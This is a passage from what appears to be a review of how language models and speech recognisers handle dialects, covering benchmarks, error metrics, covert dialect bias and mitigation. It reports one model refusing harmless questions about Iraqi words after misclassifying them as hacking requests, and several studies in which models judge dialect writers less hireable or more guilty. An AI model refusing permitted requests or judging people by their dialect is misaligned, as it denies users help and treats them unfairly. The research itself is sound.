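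In Bengali dialects, spaces cause the same trouble. People write the phrase for "does not feel good" as three words or as one, and a word-by-word comparison treats these as completely different. Sami and colleagues compared automatic scores with native speakers' ratings of 125 translations. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, BLEU reached 0.07, chrF, which compares runs of letters, reached 0.19, and the best judge model reached 0.51.

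Sami and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure of the older scores, which is only partly fair because their measure penalises a score for being too low overall as well as for ranking translations badly. Ordinary correlation ignores the overall level, and by that measure BLEU reached 0.40, chrF 0.47 and the best judge model 0.52. BLEU is therefore a poor guide to how good a dialect translation is, but it is still somewhat useful for telling better translations from worse ones. A low BLEU score in a dialect is not evidence of a dialect gap, because words in a dialect, unlike those in the standard version, can be spelled in more than one way.

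Judge models also make mistakes about spelling. In one translation into the dialect of Noakhali, the system spelled the word for "one" differently from the reference, though both spellings sound the same. A native speaker gave the translation 10 out of 10, while the two judge models gave it 7 and 6.

### Whether the gap is only unfamiliar spelling

The trouble models have with AAVE seems to go beyond the effect of typing errors, even though spellings such as *gon'* and *runnin'* can look like them. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the SAE problems until the text was even harder to predict than AAVE. The two larger of the three models they tried still did worse on AAVE. Yang's later comparison with random character errors, described earlier, had the same result.

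The Multi-VALUE results are stronger evidence against this objection, because Pan and colleagues changed grammar and left nearly all the spelling alone, and accuracy still fell. Spelling may well still add to the problem. The apostrophe, *up*, *in*, *gon* and *gotta* are among the features that best distinguish the AAVE problems from the SAE ones. GPT-4o did worse on problems with more of these features, but the correlation was about −0.32, so the features explain only around a tenth of the variation.

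The best way to measure the effect of spelling would be to have AAVE speakers write each problem twice, once with their own spellings and once with standard ones. Spelling could account for a larger share of the performance gap in Scots or Bengali dialects, where writers vary their spelling much more.

### Whether newer models are closing the gap

The gap has shrunk in percentage points. The table shows how OpenAI's models scored on ReDial when they reasoned step by step. The first four rows are from Lin and colleagues. The last is from Yang, who corrected some of the problems and turned them into multiple-choice questions, so it is only roughly comparable.

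| Model | Wrong answers in SAE | Wrong answers in AAVE | Extra mistakes in AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.3% | 58.4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 29.4% | 41.0% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 17.4% | 21.6% | 24% |
| o1 | 10.8% | 13.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 35% |

The gap between AAVE and SAE fell from about 10 points to about 3, mostly because the models now make few mistakes in either. They still give about a quarter to a third more wrong answers in AAVE than in SAE, and this ratio has not clearly improved since GPT-3.5. The smaller gap matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, while the steady ratio suggests that developers have improved reasoning in general without doing much about dialect.

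Some of the remaining mistakes may come from ambiguous rewrites of the questions, which make up a growing share of errors as models approach a perfect score. Pan and colleagues point out that people may also struggle with unfamiliar dialect grammar. If AAVE speakers solved both versions of each problem and did slightly worse on the AAVE ones, that difference should be subtracted from the models' gap.

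Arabic results show a similar pattern with model size. Altakrori and colleagues later tested two versions of the Arabic model Jais 2. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 12 points higher on dialects than the 8-billion-parameter version, but the gap between dialects and Modern Standard Arabic narrowed only from 3.7 points to 3.5.

In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three days after its release, on Iraqi Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic. They report that most systems scored 14 to 18 points lower on Iraqi Arabic. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.4 on Iraqi Arabic and 100 on Modern Standard Arabic.

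These two parts do not match, since the Iraqi part has an extra task. Both contain multiple-choice questions on comprehension and general knowledge, but the Iraqi part also asks models to pick out details such as the sender and reference number from official letters. No system scored above 57 on that task, which depends on Iraqi office conventions at least as much as on dialect. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 on it. The model's Iraqi score of 84.4 is the average of the three tasks, so it must have averaged (3 × 84.4 − 53.7) / 2, or almost 100, on the other two, which leaves practically no gap on everyday Iraqi vocabulary and knowledge of Iraq.

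The results on the Iraqi test are impressive, but the questions were too easy to reveal much about the best models. Nine systems had perfect scores in Modern Standard Arabic, on just 40 questions. ReDial suggests that a gap between dialect and standard language is more likely to appear when a problem also requires several steps of reasoning, and the Iraqi test has no such problems.

Another current model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, refused to answer seven questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, including *khosh* ("good") and the word for "children". Its safety system had classified the questions as dangerous requests about hacking. No earlier test had looked for this kind of failure. The model refused nothing in Modern Standard Arabic, and none of the other 26 systems refused anything. Claude Fable 5 answered nearly all the remaining Iraqi comprehension questions correctly,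 so it probably knew the words.

A model that scores well at reading a dialect may not be able to write it. *DiaLLM* found that preference training hardly changed scores on standard tests but visibly changed the dialect the models wrote. Alseelawi and Aljumaily wrote 150 tasks that require models to produce Iraqi Arabic, translate it or handle sensitive requests, but they are withholding the scores until people have judged the answers.

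## How speech recognition handles regional speech

Many people who speak a dialect every day write in the standard language, so a dialect gap is more likely to affect them when they talk to a computer than when they type. Automatic subtitles, dictation and call transcripts all depend on speech recognition. A chatbot that works from a transcript can only respond to the transcribed words, even if it would have understood what the speaker actually said.

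### From sound to words

A recogniser first measures how much energy a recording has at each pitch, typically a hundred times a second. A neural network called an *encoder* turns these measurements into hidden states like those a language model computes from text. A *decoder* then writes the transcript one token at a time, based on both the sound and the words already written.

Older recognisers used one model to score the sound and another to score the wording, then multiplied the two scores. Suppose a sound fits *gaun* four times as well as *gone*, but *gone* is 100 times as common after *she's* in the training text. *Gone* then scores 25 times higher overall. Whisper, a widely used recogniser that OpenAI first released in 2022, does both jobs with one network, but its decoder still favours wordings that were common in its training data.

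An unfamiliar accent can make a known word sound like another. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman et al., 2025) reports that Whisper wrote *email* for *female* in a Scottish call. If the word itself is unfamiliar, the decoder may put together common words that sound similar, as when Whisper turned *Cambuslang*, a town near Glasgow, into *canvas lying*. Unfamiliar grammar can make a sequence of words improbable even when each word is clear, so a recogniser may write *he's a pastor* for *he a pastor*.

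By default, Whisper also identifies the language being spoken, and accent affects the result. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that a small version of Whisper recognised English as English in 98.5% of clips with a United States accent and 96.8% with a Scottish one, but only 75.2% with a Singaporean accent and 61.4% with a Malaysian one.

In languages it handles poorly, Whisper can produce fluent text that is wrong. *BlasBench* (2026), a test of Irish speech recognition, includes a clip about someone's move to Addenbrooke's hospital in Cambridge. Whisper transcribed this in English as "ill be back to edinburghs hospital in cambridge". Another recogniser transcribed the same clip in badly misspelled Irish, an error that a reader would at least notice.

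### What word error rate counts

The usual measure of a transcript is its *word error rate* (WER):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted. *N* is the number of words in a reference transcript, which a person usually writes.

Suppose the reference transcript is the earlier Scots example, *I dinnae ken whaur she's gaun* ("I don't know where she's going"), and the recogniser writes *I didn't can where she's gone*. It substitutes four of the six words, so the WER is 67%. Replacing *whaur* with *where* preserves the meaning, but *didn't* changes the tense to the past, *can* removes the main verb and *gone* suggests that she has already left. A recogniser that correctly translated the sentence as *I don't know where she's going* would also score 67%.

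The result also depends on the language of the reference. Measured against the English sentence, the bad transcript has a word error rate (WER) of 50% and the translation 0%. A Scots reference tests whether a recogniser can write Scots, while an English one tests whether it can convey what a Scots speaker meant. As with translation scores, the spelling of the reference matters too. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026), a public collection of Scots recordings, notes that *can't* may be *cannae* or *canny* in Edinburgh but *canna* in Aberdeen. WER counts any spelling other than the one in the reference as an error. Some newer tests, such as *Vimarsha* (2026) for Indian languages, allow for spelling variation.

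Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors and a recogniser can insert any number of them. For one four-word Irish clip in *BlasBench*, Whisper repeated *to a coward* for 333 tokens, which gives a WER of several thousand per cent. A few clips like that can dominate an average.

### Calls to two Scottish charities

Torgbi and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on about five hours of calls from each of two Scottish organisations: a housing association in the south-east and a charity in the north-east that advises people on debt, benefits, employment and immigration. For comparison, they also tested it on recordings of people from around the British Isles reading aloud. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, one copy of Whisper on 47 hours of the north-east calls and another on 46 hours of the south-east calls. The table shows the word error rates.

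| Version of Whisper | Read speech | North-east calls | South-east calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on north-east calls | 4.0% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned on south-east calls | 4.0% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

The read speech and the north-east calls differed in more than dialect, so the 30-point difference between them is not a measure of dialect. The readers had a script and a studio microphone, while the callers were on phone or internet lines, which can lose some of the sound. The callers also hesitated, corrected themselves and talked about benefits and tenancies. Whisper's training data may also have included the read recordings, since they are public.

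Comparing the two sets of calls is fairer, because both are real conversations between mostly Scottish speakers. The 11-point difference between them could mean that north-eastern speech is harder for Whisper to transcribe, but the advice charity's calls also cover a much wider range of subjects.

Fine-tuning on north-east calls cut the error rate on those calls by 9.6 points, while fine-tuning on south-east calls cut the north-east error rate by 2.8 points, or 29% as much. The equivalent figure for south-east calls was also 29%. Torgbi and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned features the two dialects share, but the models could equally have learned about phone lines, conversation or the transcribers' habits. The other 71% of the improvement could come from local dialect or local subject matter.

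The recordings could help answer this. About 18% of the housing association's advisers had English accents, so researchers could compare the error rates for their speech with those for Scottish colleagues discussing the same subjects on the same lines.

Some of the improvement is probably in style, since many of the remaining errors were differences such as *alright* for *all right*. Style differences also made fine-tuning look slightly harmful on the read speech. When a reader stumbled and said *in trough sorry trough configurations*, the fine-tuned models transcribed every word, but the reference transcript left out the slip, so the accurate version counted as wrong. Once Torgbi and colleagues standardised spacing, dates and American spellings, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original on this speech. They made some new mistakes, though, such as writing *neutrally assured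 destruction* and transcribing *snowing in Copenhagen* as *9 in Copenhagen*.

### The same words in different voices

An older American study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), separated pronunciation from wording more successfully. The researchers ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Transcripts with a WER above 50% can be treated as unusable, and these made up 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'. The figures are out of date because recognisers have improved a great deal, but the method is still useful.

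Koenecke and colleagues searched the interviews for short phrases, such as *and my mother was a*, that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. On 206 such matches, every system still made more errors for the Black speakers, usually about twice as many. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had error rates of 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Because the words were identical, the difference had to come from the sound. The researchers had also standardised spelling before scoring, changing *aks* to *ask*, for instance, so spelling didn't cause the overall gap either.

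Both recording quality and the speaker's accent affect how a recording sounds. The median word error rate was highest, at 38%, in Princeville, North Carolina, where interviewers taped the speakers on cassette in 2004. But the rates also differed between Rochester, New York (20%), and Washington, DC (31%), where the interviews were all recorded digitally in 2016. Accent is the most likely explanation for this difference, because speakers in Rochester used about half as many AAVE features per word as those in Washington, and their error rate was close to that of the white Californians in the study.

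The evidence that grammar did not matter is weaker. Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the companies' language models, so they used GPT-2 and two similar models. On average, the Black speakers' words were slightly easier for these models to predict, partly because those speakers used fewer different words. Yet *he a pastor* was much harder for GPT-2 to predict than *he's a pastor*. AAVE grammar was rare in the interviews. In 150 sampled clips averaging 47 words, a typical clip had three or four AAVE pronunciations, but only one AAVE grammatical feature appeared for every two clips. AAVE grammar could cause more errors for speakers who use it more often.

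Studies of other groups have found similar gaps. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a Pacific Northwest study in which error rates were lowest for white Americans, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama (a Native American people) and Chicano English. Gender differences are less consistent. In the 2020 study, systems made more errors with Black men's speech than with Black women's, whereas *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cites research in which YouTube's captions were worse for women.

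### Recognisers for more than a thousand languages

Developers can now train an encoder on recordings without transcripts by hiding parts of the audio and having the encoder identify what is missing. They then need far less speech with transcripts to teach it to transcribe a particular language. Meta used this approach for Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), which covers about 1,100 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to MMS, which covers more than 1,600 languages, including Scots.

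Keren and colleagues mostly report the *character error rate*, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words and so penalises spelling differences less. If the reference is *I dinnae ken whaur she's gaun* and the recogniser writes *I dinna ken whar she's gaun*, the word error rate is 33% but the character error rate is only 7%. On 81 languages that both systems cover, the largest Omnilingual model had an average character error rate of 5.6%, compared with 22.6% for Whisper large-v3.

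Being on the list does not guarantee good transcripts. Scots is one of 546 low-resource languages, each with less than ten hours of transcribed speech in the training data. The average character error rate for these languages was 18%, and only 195 of them had a rate below 10%. Scots may well do better than average, because much of what the model learned from English should carry over.

The list is also based mainly on language codes. English has a single entry, so recognition of AAVE depends on how much AAVE the English recordings contain.

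Another version of the system can transcribe a language it wasn't trained on if a user supplies a few recordings with transcripts. In one demonstration, Keren and colleagues left German out of the training data. Without examples, the model transcribed *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as *vas komt als nekstes*. With examples, it wrote *was komt als nächstes*, with one letter missing. Across 32 languages left out in this way, the average character error rate was 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model without them. Someone in Aberdeen could in principle supply ten recordings transcribed in north-eastern spelling and get transcripts spelled the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether this works for a dialect when the model has already been trained on its close relatives.

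Scots was also one of 26 languages in a 2025 Mozilla competition on spontaneous speech. Ivanov, who won three of the four categories, started from MMS (*Shared Task*). Rafkin, DeGenaro and Yang (2026), in *Task Arithmetic with Support Languages for Low-Resource ASR*, used Whisper, which has no setting for Scots, so they set it to English. Their large version of Whisper did worse than their tiny one on most languages, but better on Scots, Betawi and Papantla Totonac. One explanation is that Scots is close to English and Betawi to Malay, both of which Whisper was trained on, and a large model learns more from that training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Papantla Totonac, from Mexico, has no such relative.

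The competition is a limited guide to how well recognisers handle Scots. Rafkin and colleagues cut recordings off at 30 seconds, the most Whisper can process at once. Clips in the 2026 release of the Scots collection average 56 seconds, so this cut would remove nearly half of a typical clip, and every missing word would count as an error. The collection has only 21 speakers and about 11 hours of speech, so a few people could noticeably change a system's score.

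Larger tests are starting to appear. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) says that recognition of standard Mandarin is strong, but that results from earlier studies of Chinese dialects were hard to compare because the studies used different test sets. The challenge provides about 17 hours of test speech for each of 16 dialect categories.

### What the errors cost

Both Scottish organisations use their transcripts to write summaries for their records and for following up with clients, so a wrong word can end up in someone's file. Torgbi and colleagues warn that mistakes could affect callers' well-being, but they do not report a case of this. Koenecke and colleagues warn of harm when employers use software to assess job interviews or courts use it to transcribe proceedings, but they do not document any cases either.

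The staff time needed for corrections is easier to estimate. At the original error rate, someone correcting the transcript of a 1,000-word call to the north-east charity would have to make about 336 changes to match the reference. Fine-tuning reduces that to 240. Many of these changes are trivial, but the person has to check the whole call to find the ones that matter.

If a caller says *I dinnae get housing benefit* and the transcript reads *I didn't get housing benefit*, the word error rate (WER) is 20%, the same as for the correct standard English version, *I don't get housing benefit*. But *didn't* changes the caller's present situation into a past one, and an adviser who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt it. A charity choosing a recogniser would learn more from the number of errors that change a fact about the client than from the WER.

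## How models judge people by their dialect

Dialect can count against a speaker even when their words are transcribed perfectly. If an employer uses a language model to assess interviews, or a landlord uses one to sort enquiries, the model's assessment of a person may depend on their grammar as well as on what they say. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same message in two varieties of a language and asking it about the writer.

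### The matched-guise method

Sociolinguists have run this kind of test on people since 1960, when Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual speakers in Montreal reading the same passage in English and in French. Listeners, who thought they were hearing different people, rated each voice for traits such as intelligence and kindness. Each version is called a *guise*, so the method is known as the *matched-guise test*. *Aligning to What?* (2025) explains that the test assumes any difference in the ratings reflects the listener's attitude to the speaker's group, because the message is the same. The method is useful because people may hide their prejudices when asked about them directly.

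Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They put a text into a sentence such as *a person who says … tends to be* and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If *lazy* has a probability of 0.3% after an AAVE text and 0.2% after the SAE version, the ratio is 1.5. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over many texts, measures how strongly the model associates *lazy* with AAVE.

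Most of the evidence came from 2,019 AAVE tweets that people had rewritten in SAE. One tweet begins *I be so happy when I wake up*, and its SAE version begins *I am so happy*. Since real job applicants do not all write the same thing, Hofmann and colleagues also used unrelated tweets in each variety and got similar results.

### Hidden and stated attitudes

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. In GPT-2 and two other early models, the five adjectives most associated with AAVE included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. All three were also among the five that Americans most associated with African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

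When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favourable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as *brilliant*. The paper calls these stated attitudes *overt* and those triggered by dialect *covert*.

Training with human feedback seems to have improved only the overt attitudes. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the rating of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.2 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.0 in GPT-3.5. The rating for AAVE speakers barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0. Larger models showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice than smaller ones, although they were better at predicting AAVE text.

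Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match writers to jobs. The jobs most associated with SAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those most associated with AAVE included cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and comedy. A job's association with AAVE accounted for about a fifth of the variation in occupational prestige.

In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAVE writers and 62.1% of SAE writers. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAVE writers and 22.8% of SAE writers. Real courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, and the averages include GPT-2, which wasn't trained to answer questions. The trials are still good evidence that dialect can shift a model's verdict when the model has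 no other information.

The paired tweets differ in more than dialect. The AAVE version of the dream tweet, for example, has the spelling *cus*, which is informal in any variety. But Hofmann and colleagues found that individual features of AAVE grammar, such as the habitual *be*, also triggered the stereotypes. Their tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

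### What later models show

The gap between overt and covert attitudes has persisted in later models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable when the text used a typically Black first name instead of a typically white one, by an average of 3 percentage points. Changing the same text from SAE to AAVE made every model less likely to call the person hireable, by an average of 31 points.

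When a text was in AAVE, the share of yes answers also fell by 77 percentage points when models were asked if it sounded professional, by 69 points when asked if the writer was educated and by 18 points when asked if the writer was intelligent. Eighteen models rated AAVE messages as more toxic, and judgements like this lead filters to remove dialect from training data.

The result for professional tone is the least worrying, because many AAVE speakers would themselves avoid AAVE in a formal letter. The hireability and intelligence results are harder to excuse, but they come from only 15 pairs of short introductions. Törnberg also added AAVE features systematically, so the texts may use them more often than people do when they write.

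Törnberg suggests that developers trained away name-based bias, which auditors look for, and overcorrected. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not compare models before and after such training.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) used Hofmann and colleagues' method to ask ten open models about prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates. They had a language model rewrite 260 of the same AAVE tweets in Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, and two native speakers checked the results. Compared with SAE, negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after AAVE, 13% more probable after Pidgin and 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English.

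As a check, they also replaced the dialect text with a trivial fact, such as that the person likes red or likes blue. Changing the dialect moved the adjectives' probabilities only 3% to 51% further than changing the favourite colour did. Some opposites also became more probable together, such as *loud* and *quiet* for Pidgin speakers as roommates, and *dirty* and *clean* for AAVE speakers. A large shift in one word, such as *foreign* becoming more than twice as probable for Pidgin-speaking neighbours, is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall direction is more reliable, because random shifts should mostly cancel out across sentences. All ten models associated AAVE-speaking roommates with more negative adjectives.

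Abdullah and Orji conclude that prestige matters separately from nationality and race, because both Nigerian varieties come from the same country. Formality could also explain the result. The models predicted the Nigerian Standard English versions more easily than the SAE tweets, which suggests that translation had made those versions more polished.

### Seven regional varieties in Germany

Race plays little part in attitudes to Bavarian. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini on seven varieties: Low German, North Frisian, Saterland Frisian, Ripuarian (spoken around Cologne), Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. Linguists usually count the two Frisian varieties as separate languages, but the pattern of bias was much the same for all seven.

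For each variety, Bui and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia texts, had GPT-4o translate them literally into standard German and had a native speaker correct the results. They showed a model both versions, attributed to Writer A and Writer B. In a second condition, they left out the texts and said only that one writer used standard German and the other a named dialect. They looked for six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers: uneducated, careless, closed-minded, temperamental, rural and friendly.

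In the association task, the model had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five adjectives expressed a trait, such as *illiterate*, and five expressed its opposite, such as *scholarly*. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite, minus 1. If both shares are 80%, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A model with no preference scores 0 on average, and one that always follows the stereotype scores 1.

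GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for *uneducated* when given the texts. Scores for 113 of 120 combinations of model, trait and condition differed significantly from zero. Friendliness was the one clearly positive trait. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendlier, but most of the models with a significant result for this trait assigned them the unfriendly adjectives.

In the decision task, the model first wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation based on the profiles. One scenario was a careers fair with stalls hiring for jobs such as psychiatrist and farmworker. Others involved choosing a home among skyscrapers or open fields, or a revision plan for an exam. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for *uneducated* from the texts alone, which means it recommended the job needing less education for the dialect writer in about 95% of its decisions. In this task, the models did treat dialect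 writers as friendlier.

The table shows the median effect size (Cohen's *d*) across the ten models in the decision task. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Trait | Model sees dialect text | Model is told the dialect's name |
|---|---|---|
| Uneducated | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Careless | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rural | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Closed-minded | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Temperamental | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Friendly | 0.3 | 0.4 |

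Individual models differed widely from these medians. For *uneducated*, the effect of dialect text ranged from 0.15 in the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse to 1.15 in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Effect sizes in the association task are much less informative. The calculation divides by the variation in a model's answers, and GPT-5 Mini's answers hardly varied, so its effect size for *uneducated* was 50.

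Bui and colleagues also tested whether models are biased against any text with mistakes in it. They garbled about half the words in the standard texts, which made them harder for models to predict than the dialect texts. The association bias was still stronger against dialect for every trait except friendliness. When they let eight of the models answer *none* or *both*, the bias shrank but mostly remained significant.

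### Why naming the dialect increased the bias

The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested were more favourable when African Americans were named, but naming a German dialect made models less favourable. In the decision task, naming a dialect and showing text written in it gave significantly different results in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced more bias in 88% of those.

The two results are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and Bui and colleagues named a way of writing. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting Black people, and probably much less hard to stop them from insulting people who write Alemannic. A label also specifies exactly which contrast to use, whereas the model has to infer the contrast from a text.

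Research on Dutch has found a similar pattern. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words to names typical of people with or without a migration background. Straattaal is a youth variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan (a Surinamese creole), Moroccan languages and English. Labelling the varieties and the groups raised the bias by 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. The labels made no difference to 40 Dutch people who did a similar task.

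### Rating two people side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed models one text at a time, but an employer choosing between applicants may show a model several at once. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test whether this affects models' judgments. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

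When the models rated tweets separately, they showed a significant but often small bias towards SAE on nearly every trait. The largest effects, about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, were for traits such as how articulate a tweet was. When the models rated both versions of each tweet together, the bias generally grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. Naming the dialects further increased the side-by-side bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

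One likely reason is that two tweets with the same meaning differ in little except dialect, so a model that scores both has little else to base different scores on. Real applicants also differ in experience and in what they say, which may weaken the effect. Even so, the experiment suggests that an audit of a ranking system may miss dialect bias if it checks one application at a time.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

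Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B by training it to give each AAVE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the effect size for about half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the effect size fell for four traits and rose for eight. A model can evidently learn to give matching scores in one format while still associating the dialect with those traits.

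Telling models to be fair reduced the bias in most cases, including in side-by-side comparisons, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that writing style still affected the marks models gave to answers with the same content, even when the models were told to ignore it.

Changing a model's hidden states may work better. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that this increased models' tendency to continue AAVE text in AAVE about twice as much as the best alternative did. But a model that is more likely to write *Imma* could still judge people who use the word less favorably.

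### From forced choices to real decisions

A forced choice shows which writer a model favors and how consistently, but not how strongly. Suppose a model assigns a 51% probability to the standard writer being the better psychiatrist and always picks the likelier candidate. It will score the maximum of 1, the same as a model that assigns 100%. A real employer would also know each applicant's qualifications, which could easily outweigh such a small preference.

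People's answers to forced choices are hard to interpret too. In Oldenhof and colleagues' test on 40 Dutch people, 100 of the 160 completed rounds followed the stereotype perfectly. The researchers suspect that participants noticed the two kinds of words and sorted each kind as a group. Models may do the same with adjectives, although assigning *illiterate* to the Bavarian writer still depends on which writer the model associates with the word.

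Good field evidence shows that people discriminate by dialect. In a 1999 study that Abdullah and Orji describe, one man telephoned the same American landlords in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used AAVE or Chicano English. Bui and colleagues cite research showing that German dialect speakers earn less and do worse in hiring.

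No comparable study has followed real applicants, pupils or suspects through a system that uses a language model and measured how much their dialect disadvantaged them. Abdullah and Orji say that their results do not establish harm in real decisions, as do Kondapally and colleagues. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests how models assess interview answers that contain hedges such as *I think*, and leaves accent and dialect to future work.

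Research on essay grading is related, but it concerns non-native writers rather than dialect speakers. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) used GPT-4o to score essays from a collection of over 25,000 student essays. GPT-4o made larger scoring errors for non-native speakers of English when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

The risk also depends on whether dialect reaches the model. Most people write a CV in the standard language, so dialect would mainly reach a hiring system through interview transcripts or social media posts. A pupil's essay or a recorded police interview may contain more of it. A more realistic test would give models complete applications, vary both the dialect and the qualifications, and calculate how many years of experience would offset the effect of dialect.

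### Whether models are more prejudiced than people

Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded from people. The comparison is unfair to the models because the people had chosen adjectives for a named racial group, which invites polite answers, at least in recent decades, while the models responded to dialect without any mention of race. A fairer comparison would give people the same tweets and the same question.

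Studies that give people and models similar tasks find less of a difference. On the Straattaal task, people averaged 0.84, while the models ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3 30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word lists differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The scores also measure whom people and models expect to use Straattaal, not whether they think badly of those speakers.

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared judgements of competence and warmth more directly. In the study, 1,536 Japanese people and six models rated the writers of emails, which were either by learners of Japanese or rewritten by native speakers. On a five-point scale, people rated the learners 0.57 points lower for qualities such as intelligence and 0.49 lower for qualities such as warmth. GPT-5.4's gap was slightly larger than people's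 for competence, at 0.62, but every model's gap was smaller than people's for warmth. Attitudes to dialect speakers may differ, since their grammar is not a mistaken attempt at the standard.

A model that is no more prejudiced than the average person could still do more harm. If one landlord rejects a caller for their accent, another may not. But if many landlords use the same model, it may mark the caller down every time. Switching to another model might not help much, since all 19 that Törnberg tested rated AAVE writers as less hireable.

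## Ways to improve coverage, and who decides what is correct

Developers can make a model serve dialect speakers better by changing the text before the model processes it or by training the model further. Both approaches have worked better for understanding dialect than for writing it. Writing is harder partly because, for many varieties, nobody has decided which forms are correct.

### Converting dialect to the standard first

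The Javanese phrase *kaya sawetara ahli liyane* means "like some other experts". M2M-100, an older translation model, translated it as "rich a handful of other experts", apparently because *kaya* means "rich" in Indonesian, a related language with more resources. When *DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first two words with their Indonesian equivalents, the model translated the phrase correctly.

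The method needs only a list of matching words. A program looks up each dialect word and, if the list has an entry, substitutes the word from the better-resourced language. Nobody has to retrain the model, so this also works with commercial models whose parameters are secret.

Bafna and colleagues tested this kind of word replacement on 49 relatives of Indonesian, Hindi, Turkish, Italian, Standard Arabic and Haitian Creole, translating each into English. For the varieties that M2M-100 had translated badly, replacing function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, raised the BLEU score by an average of 4.3 points. Replacing all the other words instead raised it by only 0.5. The right equivalent of a noun or verb depends more on context, so a word list often gives the wrong one. A language has few function words, so speakers could list them fairly quickly.

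The lists in the experiment were poor. In a manual check of four languages, only 56.5% of the function words had a correct translation. Even a poor list can help with a variety the model barely understands, but replacing words in French or Spanish, which the model already handled well, made the translations worse. The method also misses grammatical elements attached to other words. The program replaced 39% of the words in the Romance texts but only 16% in the Arabic texts.

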